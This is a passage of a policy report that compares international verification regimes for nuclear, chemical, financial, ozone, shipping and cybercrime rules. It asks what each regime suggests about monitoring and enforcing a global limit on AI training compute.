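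On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). By November 2025 they had returned to many undamaged facilities, Grossi told the board in an IAEA statement (2025). Access shrank after a new war began in February 2026. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026).

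The agency does not know where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is, or whether it still exists in a usable form. The stock is enriched to about 60%, so it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities by the agency's measure. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). That does not mean the agency found that Iran had diverted material.

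Iran argues that the bombing made safe access to the damaged sites impossible and that inspections must be part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The United States and three European governments reply that no technical obstacle remains. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Yeni Şafak reported that both countries also voted against the agenda of a Council session that Grossi addressed, though vetoes do not apply to procedural votes.

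Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for using force. The strikes may have set back Iran's nuclear programme, but they also ended inspections at the most important sites. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the agency's legal authority as cover for military action. Any country that feared an attack on its data centres would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out, because an attacker could use a register of its chips to choose targets.

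### The test-ban network

Underground nuclear tests are easier to detect from abroad because their seismic waves travel across borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 created an organisation in Vienna to watch for such tests. Its network has 337 facilities worldwide, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), a comparison of arms control inspections from Uppsala University. Most are monitoring stations, and the rest are laboratories.

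The largest group of stations records vibrations in the ground. Locating an explosion from arrival times takes several stations. Suppose the waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and reach station A ten seconds before station B. The explosion was then 80 kilometres closer to A than to B, which places it along a curve on the map. The arrival time at a third station gives another curve, and the explosion happened where the two curves cross. Readings from more stations reduce the error and help estimate the depth.

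Other stations detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and some sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. In October 2006, when the network was still incomplete, more than twenty stations recorded North Korea's first test, although the explosion was equivalent to less than a thousand tons of TNT. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test.

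The treaty is still not in force. All 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear technology must ratify it first, and nine have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification, including the United States, China and Russia. The network can operate anyway because a preparatory commission builds and runs it under agreements with the host countries. Members pay for it and receive all its data, which also help with earthquake research and tsunami warnings. The network can locate a suspicious explosion, but nobody can use the treaty to demand an on-site inspection until it takes effect.

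Governments could follow this order for compute and start sharing measurements before they agree on a limit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a Global AI Monitoring Network that would combine electricity data, chip export data, patterns in cloud use and measurements that operators share voluntarily. A country's neighbours would detect a large nuclear test there even if it turned off its own seismic stations. But a training run does not send out waves that other countries can record, so if a country withheld its electricity records, nobody else could replace them.

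### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most powerful inspection rule of any treaty discussed here. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. Wasil and colleagues note that the suspected state cannot refuse.

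The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, which can add up to five days. Chemical residues can remain for much longer than that, but a large cluster could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within those five days.

There is no public record of any member requesting a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request one when a great power protects the violator. That explanation fits Syria under Assad, which Russia protected. It does not explain why the United States, which has publicly accused Russia itself of violations, has not asked for an inspection there.

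A government that requests a challenge inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it will look foolish or dishonest if inspectors find nothing. The accused government can respond with its own request, perhaps to inspect a sensitive military laboratory, and the OPCW's council can penalise a member for an abusive request. Governments also have quieter options, such as asking for clarification or inviting OPCW experts to examine samples from an attack on their own territory. No government has yet requested a challenge inspection, so the first request would be a major diplomatic event.

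By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, without a challenge inspection. But the main alternative to a challenge inspection is to rely on what a country declares, and that failed badly in Syria.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors soon found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly without resolving most of them. Chemical attacks continued, and a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian government for several of them, including a sarin attack in 2017. Russia then blocked the investigation's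 renewal in the Security Council. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia's support prevented stronger measures, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). Syria's new government is now helping the OPCW to dispose of what remains, according to the Arms Control Association.

The voting rule in a compute treaty may therefore matter less than it seems. The consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the United States or China block an inspection, but no inspection has taken place even under the chemical convention's much more permissive rule. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual readings trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. If a monitoring body watched 1,000 sites and had false alarms at 1% of them each month, it would make about 120 unnecessary visits a year. That looks manageable,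 since the nuclear agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. But such triggers would seldom help at undeclared sites.

### Neighbours who inspect each other

Two regional bodies have gone further than global ones in checking nuclear material across borders. In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule, and each had nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit. In 1991, by then under civilian governments, they set up a joint agency, ABACC, in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. A further agreement brought in the IAEA, which draws its own conclusions.

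The joint nuclear inspection agency that Argentina and Brazil founded in 1991 is probably the closest precedent for inspectors from the United States and China working in each other's data centres. Each side has experts who know what to look for and a reason to be thorough, while the IAEA can reassure other countries that the two are not covering for each other. However, the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil had eased before the agency existed. Their presidents had visited each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s, and neither country had nuclear weapons to give up. The agency made existing trust more durable, but there is little sign that it could have created that trust by itself.

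Members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, have allowed European Commission officials to inspect their civilian nuclear sites since the late 1950s. The Commission can also punish companies without waiting for a national government to act. In 1990 it placed a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months for sending enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it. A compute monitoring body with that power could act against a data centre even if the host state preferred not to.

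The IAEA also checks Euratom's members. In 1992 the two organisations agreed to share equipment, coordinate their inspection schedules and exchange data, while the IAEA kept its ability to verify independently. Scher and colleagues want similar independence for the American and Chinese checks in their draft. But Euratom's members already had common institutions and a court that could settle disputes, which the United States and China lack.

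### How far the comparison with chips goes

Chips and nuclear material share the features that made nuclear inspection possible. Few factories can produce advanced chips or enriched uranium, a dangerous project needs large amounts of either, and large facilities are hard to hide. Chips are even easier to count than nuclear material because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Plutonium often comes as powder or liquid, which inspectors can measure only approximately. In a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

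Counting is much less useful for chips than for plutonium. Plutonium in a secret bomb is missing from the plant it came from, so a careful count can reveal the loss. If a developer uses declared chips for an illegal run, every chip is still in place. Inspectors would also have to account for how the chips were used, which is why the schemes described earlier depend on logs and power measurements.

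Nuclear work also leaves physical evidence. Uranium particles gave inspectors a clue in Syria even after a bombing and a clean-up, and samples contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. Nobody has found a comparable trace in a chip. An operator can delete logs, and an illegal run produces a file that can be copied to another country in seconds. Inspectors can take back stolen plutonium if they find it, but finding one copy of a model does not secure the others.

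Andersson Sundén and colleagues emphasise that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Someone inspecting AI would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A compute limit largely avoids that judgement by banning any training run above a certain size.

The agency has used the same figures for significant quantities for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. AI training methods do change, and the computation needed for a given ability may fall threefold every year. If the uranium-235 needed for a bomb fell that fast, 25 kg would become less than 1 kg in three years, and the agency would have to search for much smaller stocks with the same staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection rules to need continuous revision for this reason, while the chemical convention's procedures from 1997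 still largely work.

They also point out that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap would be a bigger problem when hiring inspectors to read a developer's code than when hiring them to count chips.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the nuclear agency uses. A public database of news, company announcements and shipping information seemed highly feasible, because researchers could build it without any government's permission. The agency's own database collects new items twice a day for analysts to check. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres already provides part of such a database for AI. Krawec rated lists of the hardware at each site as less feasible today, since they require a central body with the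 power to demand them. If governments agreed to a treaty that created such a body, that would remove the main obstacle.

The most serious difference is political, because a compute limit would have to apply above all to the United States and China, where nuclear inspections are most limited. The nuclear agency's full inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons. In the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, it covers only selected facilities, and those governments may withdraw material from its checks, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. The agency's success with countries such as Japan or Germany is therefore poor evidence that the United States and China would accept strict inspections.

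The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their own weapons under bilateral treaties. Russia stopped inspections under the last of these, New START, in August 2022, and suspended its participation six months later because of Western support for Ukraine. Wan and colleagues report in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. They examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, but none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think verified agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. The United States and China might come to feel vulnerable to AI, but they have little trust in each other.

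The Biological Weapons Convention, one of five international security agreements that Wasil and colleagues compared, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a member, until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal for verification, partly to protect company secrets, and AI companies would raise the same objection. Despite its failures, the International Atomic Energy Agency did far better, detecting North Korea's false declaration within months of its first inspections there.

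Wasil argues that an AI agreement would not have to last forever. A pause in the race of 10, 30 or 50 years could give researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely, so an agreement that later collapsed might still have served its purpose. By that standard, the nuclear system looks quite successful, since it has slowed the spread of weapons for more than half a century. But gaps in inspection would matter more under a compute limit. By the agency's November 2026 report, inspectors had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium for 17 months. If they lost track of a data centre with 10,000 H100s for that long, the chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at half speed, which is more than 200 times the lowest proposed ceiling but less than a quarter of the highest.

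## The record of bodies against money laundering, ozone depletion, unsafe ships and cybercrime

Nuclear and chemical inspectors mainly check on governments. A compute limit would also have to restrain companies, which can avoid or leave countries with strict rules. Regulators of banks, chemicals and shipping, and bodies that fight online crime, have dealt with that problem for decades without a world police force. They have connected national authorities in different ways, with mixed results.

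### Payments below the reporting limit

Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money so that its owner can spend it. Many countries require banks to report large cash payments, and some customers split a payment to stay below the reporting limit. The American legal term for this is structuring, and dividing a training run is similarly called "compute structuring".

The United States requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and has three defences against customers splitting payments to stay below that limit. Banks must add up all the cash a person pays in on the same day, so three deposits of $4,000 count as $12,000. They must also report suspicious transactions, including many below the limit. Deliberately splitting a payment to avoid a report is a crime, even if the customer earned the money honestly.

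A bank can add up only the payments it handles. Each country therefore has a financial intelligence unit, an office that collects reports from all the country's banks and looks for connections. The Egmont Group, which a few of these units founded in Brussels in 1995, now links about 180 of them through a secure network. A unit that suspects someone can ask a foreign unit to search its records, or can send a warning unprompted.

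The Egmont Group has no central database, so investigators who follow money through five countries may have to ask five financial intelligence units. Egmont's guidance suggests answering an ordinary request within about a month. A unit also needs the sender's consent before passing an answer to police or prosecutors, much like under the intelligence rules described earlier. Units in the European Union can partly make up for the lack of a central database by comparing coded lists of names, which reveal that two units are interested in the same person without disclosing anyone else.

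Membership gives the group some influence over governments. In 2017 it suspended Nigeria's unit over doubts about its independence and its protection of confidential information. The next year Nigeria passed a law making the unit independent, and the group readmitted it.

### Reviewing governments and naming the weak ones

Seven large economies set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write common rules against money laundering. It now has 40 rules, called the Recommendations. The FATF's account of a June 2026 meeting describes a network of more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which take part through regional bodies (FATF, 2026).

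FATF leaves the inspection of banks to governments and reviews whether they do it properly. The reviewers are government experts from other countries (Rietbroek, 2022). They read the country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and interview officials and companies. They then rate separately whether the country has the required rules and whether those rules work in practice.

FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". The country's government agrees to a plan with deadlines, and FATF checks its progress. FATF names the worst cases on a second list, often called the black list, and asks other countries to take extra precautions. In October 2025 the black list included North Korea and Myanmar, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). Countries join and leave the grey list regularly. FATF added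 Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026, and removed Algeria and Namibia in June.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) point out in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* that grey-listing does not formally restrict any transaction. But banks face more regulatory risk when they deal with a listed country, so they may check its customers more closely or avoid them. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

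Listed countries often have other problems that frighten investors, which makes the effect of listing hard to isolate. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which of many economic differences to control for, but some may remain. Lagarda and Verastegui note that companies may react during the review, before any listing, so comparing flows just before and after the announcement could understate the effect.

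The reviews have coincided with a large improvement in countries' rules. By 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness of FATF Standards* (2022). Countries did much worse at applying the rules in practice. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports that 52% of countries had the laws needed to identify companies' real owners, but only 9% met the standard for making those laws work. A regulator tracing four subsidiaries to one AI developer would need this ownership information.

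FATF, which was founded to reduce money laundering, can show that countries have changed their laws and that investors notice its lists, but nobody knows whether laundering has fallen. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that governments seized well under 1% of the money laundered through the financial system. There are no reliable yearly figures to compare with that estimate.

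FATF has also had less effect on powerful countries. Its 2016 review gave the United States the lowest mark for its rules on company ownership. The mark improved after Congress passed a reporting law, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from that law. FATF did not put the United States on the grey list at any of these points. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not add the country to either list that year, despite a request from Ukraine.

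### A banned gas in the air

Manufacturers once widely used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 led countries to end production by 2010. Governments report their own production to the treaty's secretariat. But the gas spreads around the world and stays in the air for decades, so scientists can check the global total without entering any factory.

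The calculation resembles a bank balance:

emissions = amount destroyed naturally − fall in the total

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of the gas in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then only about half as fast. If natural processes destroy about 92,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year and the total in the atmosphere falls by only 25,000, about 67,000 tonnes must have been emitted. They calculated that emissions averaged 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, which was 13,000 more than in the previous decade, even though governments were reporting almost no production.

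Montzka and colleagues tested innocent explanations for the apparent increase in CFC-11 emissions. Old foam still leaks the gas, but they calculated that the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years, which seemed improbable. Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the decline in concentration, but in the team's simulations they accounted for at most half of the apparent increase. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50%, so the source was probably in the north. After 2012, the air with extra CFC-11 that reached an observatory in Hawaii also began to carry other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

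Researchers narrowed the search using measurements from stations nearer the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the spikes in CFC-11 recorded when polluted air passed over had grown larger. They combined the readings with weather data in computer models that simulate how plumes travel, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Nature Asia (2019). Signals at stations outside Asia were consistent with falling emissions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

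Emissions then fell quickly. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, found that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in 2019, back to their level before the rise. They expect the episode to delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by only about 0.4 to 1.3 years.

The success came late. Emissions began to rise in 2013, but the first paper appeared only in May 2018, and the paper that located the source followed a year later. By 2019 the unexplained releases totalled between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes. The range is wide because the scientists had to subtract the gas leaking from old foam and were unsure how much that was.

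Publicity and enforcement probably contributed to the fall. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 in foam, and the Chinese government began inspections. But Chipperfield and colleagues also report that emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China had dropped around 2016 and 2017. Illegal production may therefore have begun to decline before anyone published the evidence.

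Researchers also never traced all of the global rise to its sources. Eastern China explained 60% of it, plus or minus 40 percentage points. Chipperfield and colleagues note that relatively few regions have stations close enough for this kind of tracing, so some of the remainder could have come from places without nearby stations.

Detecting excess emissions does not always lead to an explanation, as the case of another gas, HFC-23, shows. It is a greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in refrigerant factories, and the Protocol now covers it. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) reports that known sources should have released at most 3,700 tonnes in 2023, but measured emissions were about 14,200 tonnes. The gap has gone unexplained for years. Governments began studying options for more regional monitoring in 2021 and had reached the pilot stage by 2025. The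 discrepancy was still a concern at the treaty's meeting in November 2026, according to *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (KT Press, 2026).

Even a clear measurement may not prove a violation. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated from about 12,000 air samples that the region released 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical. The Protocol bans most uses of the chemical but lets factories use it as a raw material for other products. Someone would have to visit the factories to find out whether the emissions came from a permitted use.

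### The ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol also gave countries a reason to join. From the beginning of 1990, UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties. Later clauses extended the ban to other chemicals, and members also had to stop exporting to non-parties. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose customers and suppliers. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) says such bans are meant to encourage countries to join and to stop outsiders from benefiting from restraint they do not share.

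Members may still trade with a non-party if their joint meeting decides that the non-party fully complies with the rules. A similar exemption in a compute treaty could let Taiwan keep buying chipmaking machines without signing as a state.

Every UN member had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. The trade ban's contribution is hard to judge, because the treaty also had a fund to help developing countries with the costs, and manufacturers soon had affordable substitutes for CFCs.

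Governments gave the fund a record $965 million for 2024–2026. For the following three years, the November meeting agreed on $695 million, 28% less, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for that period, KT Press reports. The treaty still has its trade rules, but poorer members will get less help with the newer restrictions on greenhouse gases.

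### Inspecting ships in port

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registered it, and that country is responsible for the ship's safety. Owners can register a ship in a country they have no other connection with, which makes shipping a clear example of companies choosing their own regulator. Some governments earn money from registration fees, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

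After the Liberian-flagged supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany in 1978, European countries responded by using their power over their own ports. In 1982, 14 maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia has been suspended since May 2022. A ship in port is on the host's territory, so inspectors can board it without asking the flag state. They apply international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions, even to ships whose flag state never accepted those rules. If they find serious faults, they can detain the ship until the owner repairs it. Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from all of the region's ports.

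Members record every inspection in a shared database, so officials in Norway can see what their colleagues found in Spain. The system gives each ship a risk rating based on its type, age, flag, operating company and record. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, standard ones about once a year and low-risk ones every two to three years, so careful owners face fewer inspections.

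Flags have ratings too, on white, grey and black lists that cover the previous three years. The yardstick is a detention rate of 7%, with an allowance for luck. For a flag whose ships had N inspections, the two limits are:

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N))

A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed the upper limit and on the white list if they are below the lower one. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections do not appear. The figures in the table come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), except the detention rates, which are calculated from those figures.

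| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | Upper limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | 96 | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 433 | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | 25 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 15 | Black |

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the world's largest registers for foreign owners, and all three are on the white list, so competition for ships has evidently not driven them to the lowest standards. The lists are a plausible reason, since a white-listed flag can help a ship qualify for fewer inspections, which gives a registry a way to attract owners other than leniency. Some smaller registries still attract the worst ships.

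In 2025 Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 60% of them, detained 688 ships and banned 19. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from just under 3% in 2019. Ships may have become worse, or inspectors may have become better at choosing which ones to board. The Paris MoU treats the rise as a warning about standards, but found no single type of fault behind it.

Evidence on accidents would be more convincing. The Tokyo MOU, the equivalent body for Asia and the Pacific, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. According to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, it considers its success proved because casualties have fallen and correlate strongly with detentions. But ships also gained better navigation equipment over the same years, which could also have reduced casualties. The Tokyo MOU is concerned that the number of under-performing ships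 has risen for three years.

The main gap is that inspectors can board only ships that come to port. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, and that more ships are using false flags and fraudulent certificates. The system works well on owners who need European trade but has little effect on others.

### Searches in several countries on one day

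Cybercriminals often rent servers in several countries, so police who seize one may alert whoever runs the rest. European authorities have become good at acting together. The EU agency Europol helps their police, and another EU agency, Eurojust, helps their prosecutors and judges. Neither agency can raid a building itself, so national officers carry out each search under their own country's law.

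On 19 and 20 May 2026, authorities from seven countries shut down First VPN, a service that hid the internet connections of hackers and extortionists. Its operators had promised customers that no country would have jurisdiction over it. Eurojust opened a file in May 2022 at France's request, and France and the Netherlands formed a joint investigation team in November 2023 (Eurojust, 2026).

Countries set up such a team by written agreement, for one investigation and a limited period. Its members can exchange evidence without a formal request each time. EU law has provided for these teams since the early 2000s. To have a search carried out in another EU country, investigators can send that country a European Investigation Order. The receiving country normally has 30 days to accept the order and another 90 to carry it out. The First VPN operation also needed help from Britain, Switzerland and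 Ukraine, which are outside the EU, so prosecutors sent traditional requests for legal assistance as well.

Eurojust hosted 16 coordination meetings before the operation. Investigators got into the service while it was running and collected data on its users, which a task force from 16 countries analysed. Authorities then took down 33 servers, seized the service's web addresses, and searched and interviewed a suspect in Ukraine. They also told the service's users that they had been identified.

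The case suggests that seven governments can keep a secret through long preparations, which is encouraging for simultaneous inspections of data centres. However, police seldom publish accounts of operations that leaked, so successful cases do not show how often secrecy fails. The slow pace would also be a serious problem, because four years passed between the opening of the file and the raids, enough time for 14 consecutive training runs of 100 days each. Investigators used some of that time to collect evidence, but during an illegal training run, every extra week of watching would bring the model closer to completion.

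Operation Endgame, a longer campaign against malicious software, shows how much survives a raid. The first phase, in May 2024, involved authorities in at least seven countries and was the biggest operation of its kind, according to Fortune (2024). The figures for the later phases come from Eurojust's statements.

| Phase | Servers taken down | Arrests and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | 4 arrests |
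| May 2025 | More than 300 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | 326 | None reported |

Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* (2025) reports that the second phase was aimed partly at groups that had re-emerged after the first. One of its targets was DanaBot, which steals data and installs other malicious software. According to TechNadu's *Not the End Yet*, DanaBot was back about six months later, and researchers also saw the return of SmokeLoader, a target of the first phase.

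The police had removed many servers but arrested few people. Criminals who remain free can rent new servers and install the same software. A joint investigation also has no power in a country that declines to take part. US prosecutors charged 16 people over DanaBot in May 2025, including two men in Novosibirsk, Russia, whom they could not arrest.

### What each method would need to work for chips

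**Financial reporting.** Avellar and Grunewald want cloud companies to report on their large customers. These reports could go to a national compute office, as banks' reports go to national financial intelligence units. European financial intelligence units compare coded lists of names, and compute offices could do the same with lists of customers' owners and of models in training. The offices could then discover that several countries were hosting the same model without revealing their other customers to each other. They would have to answer each other within a day or two, while an Egmont request may take a month.

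The crime of structuring may be the most useful idea to borrow. In the example of twelve countries, no host state can prove a violation of the compute limit from its own records. But if each country banned dividing a run to avoid a report, each could prosecute the part done on its territory. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, since developers also split runs for ordinary reasons, such as using spare capacity. A duty to declare every split run would make intent easier to prove, because an honest developer could simply declare the run.

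Peer reviews could check whether national regulators did their job, provided that reviewers tested results as well as laws. For instance, they might use the random chip checks described earlier to test a country's register. Publicly listing countries that failed their reviews would put pressure on those that depend on foreign chips and investment. It would probably put little pressure on the United States or China, so they would need some other reason to accept criticism.

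A training run emits no gas that outsiders could measure, so they would have to compare the number of chips that factories made with the number that countries declared. The same kind of check exposed the extra CFC-11 emissions, but the chip count would have to be far more accurate. Those emissions added about a quarter to the previous level, and scientists still needed five years to detect and report them. An error of only 1% in the chip count could hide enough chips to reach even the highest proposed ceiling within months, so estimates from sales would not be accurate enough.

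A trade ban would be easier to copy, and the draft by Scher and colleagues already includes one. The ban would need China's participation, since China makes some of its own chips. It would also need an equivalent of the CFC substitutes, which let companies keep selling refrigerators. Supervised access to chips could serve this purpose for most businesses, which want to run existing models or train small ones, but it would offer nothing to a government that wanted a model above the limit.

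Port inspectors can check a ship repeatedly because it keeps returning to port, but a chip may cross a border once and then stay in the same building until it wears out, so customs officers would get only one chance to check it. The chip locks that Aguirre proposes would allow regular checks wherever the chip was. Until such locks exist, the closest substitute is to check chips when their owners need repairs, spare parts or software updates from the manufacturer, though an owner might manage without these for a while.

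The risk ratings could be adopted now for declared data centres. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, and inspectors visit 100 high-risk ones twice a year, 300 standard ones once a year and 600 low-risk ones every three years. That is 700 visits a year, compared with 2,000 if they visited every site twice a year. But a site with a good record could complete many illegal runs in three years, so low-risk sites would need continuous power monitoring between visits.

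For joint raids to work, every participating country would have to make training above the limit a crime, since many will not search a building over something that is legal at home. They would also have to sign the agreement to act as a team when they joined the treaty. Raids might then have a more lasting effect than they do on malicious software. Criminals can replace a rented server in an afternoon, but replacing thousands of advanced chips is slow and expensive if governments control sales. Copies of a trained model would be as hard to recover as copies of the DanaBot malware, so police would need to arrive before training finished.

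Under the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, one member can ask another to preserve computer data immediately, for at least 60 days, while the first prepares a full legal request. A compute treaty could add an order to pause the chips, since preserving the records would not stop the run. The monitoring body could afford to repay the owner if the run proved to be legal. If one site in a split run had 830 H100s and rented them out at $2.50 an hour each, a two-day pause would cost about $100,000.
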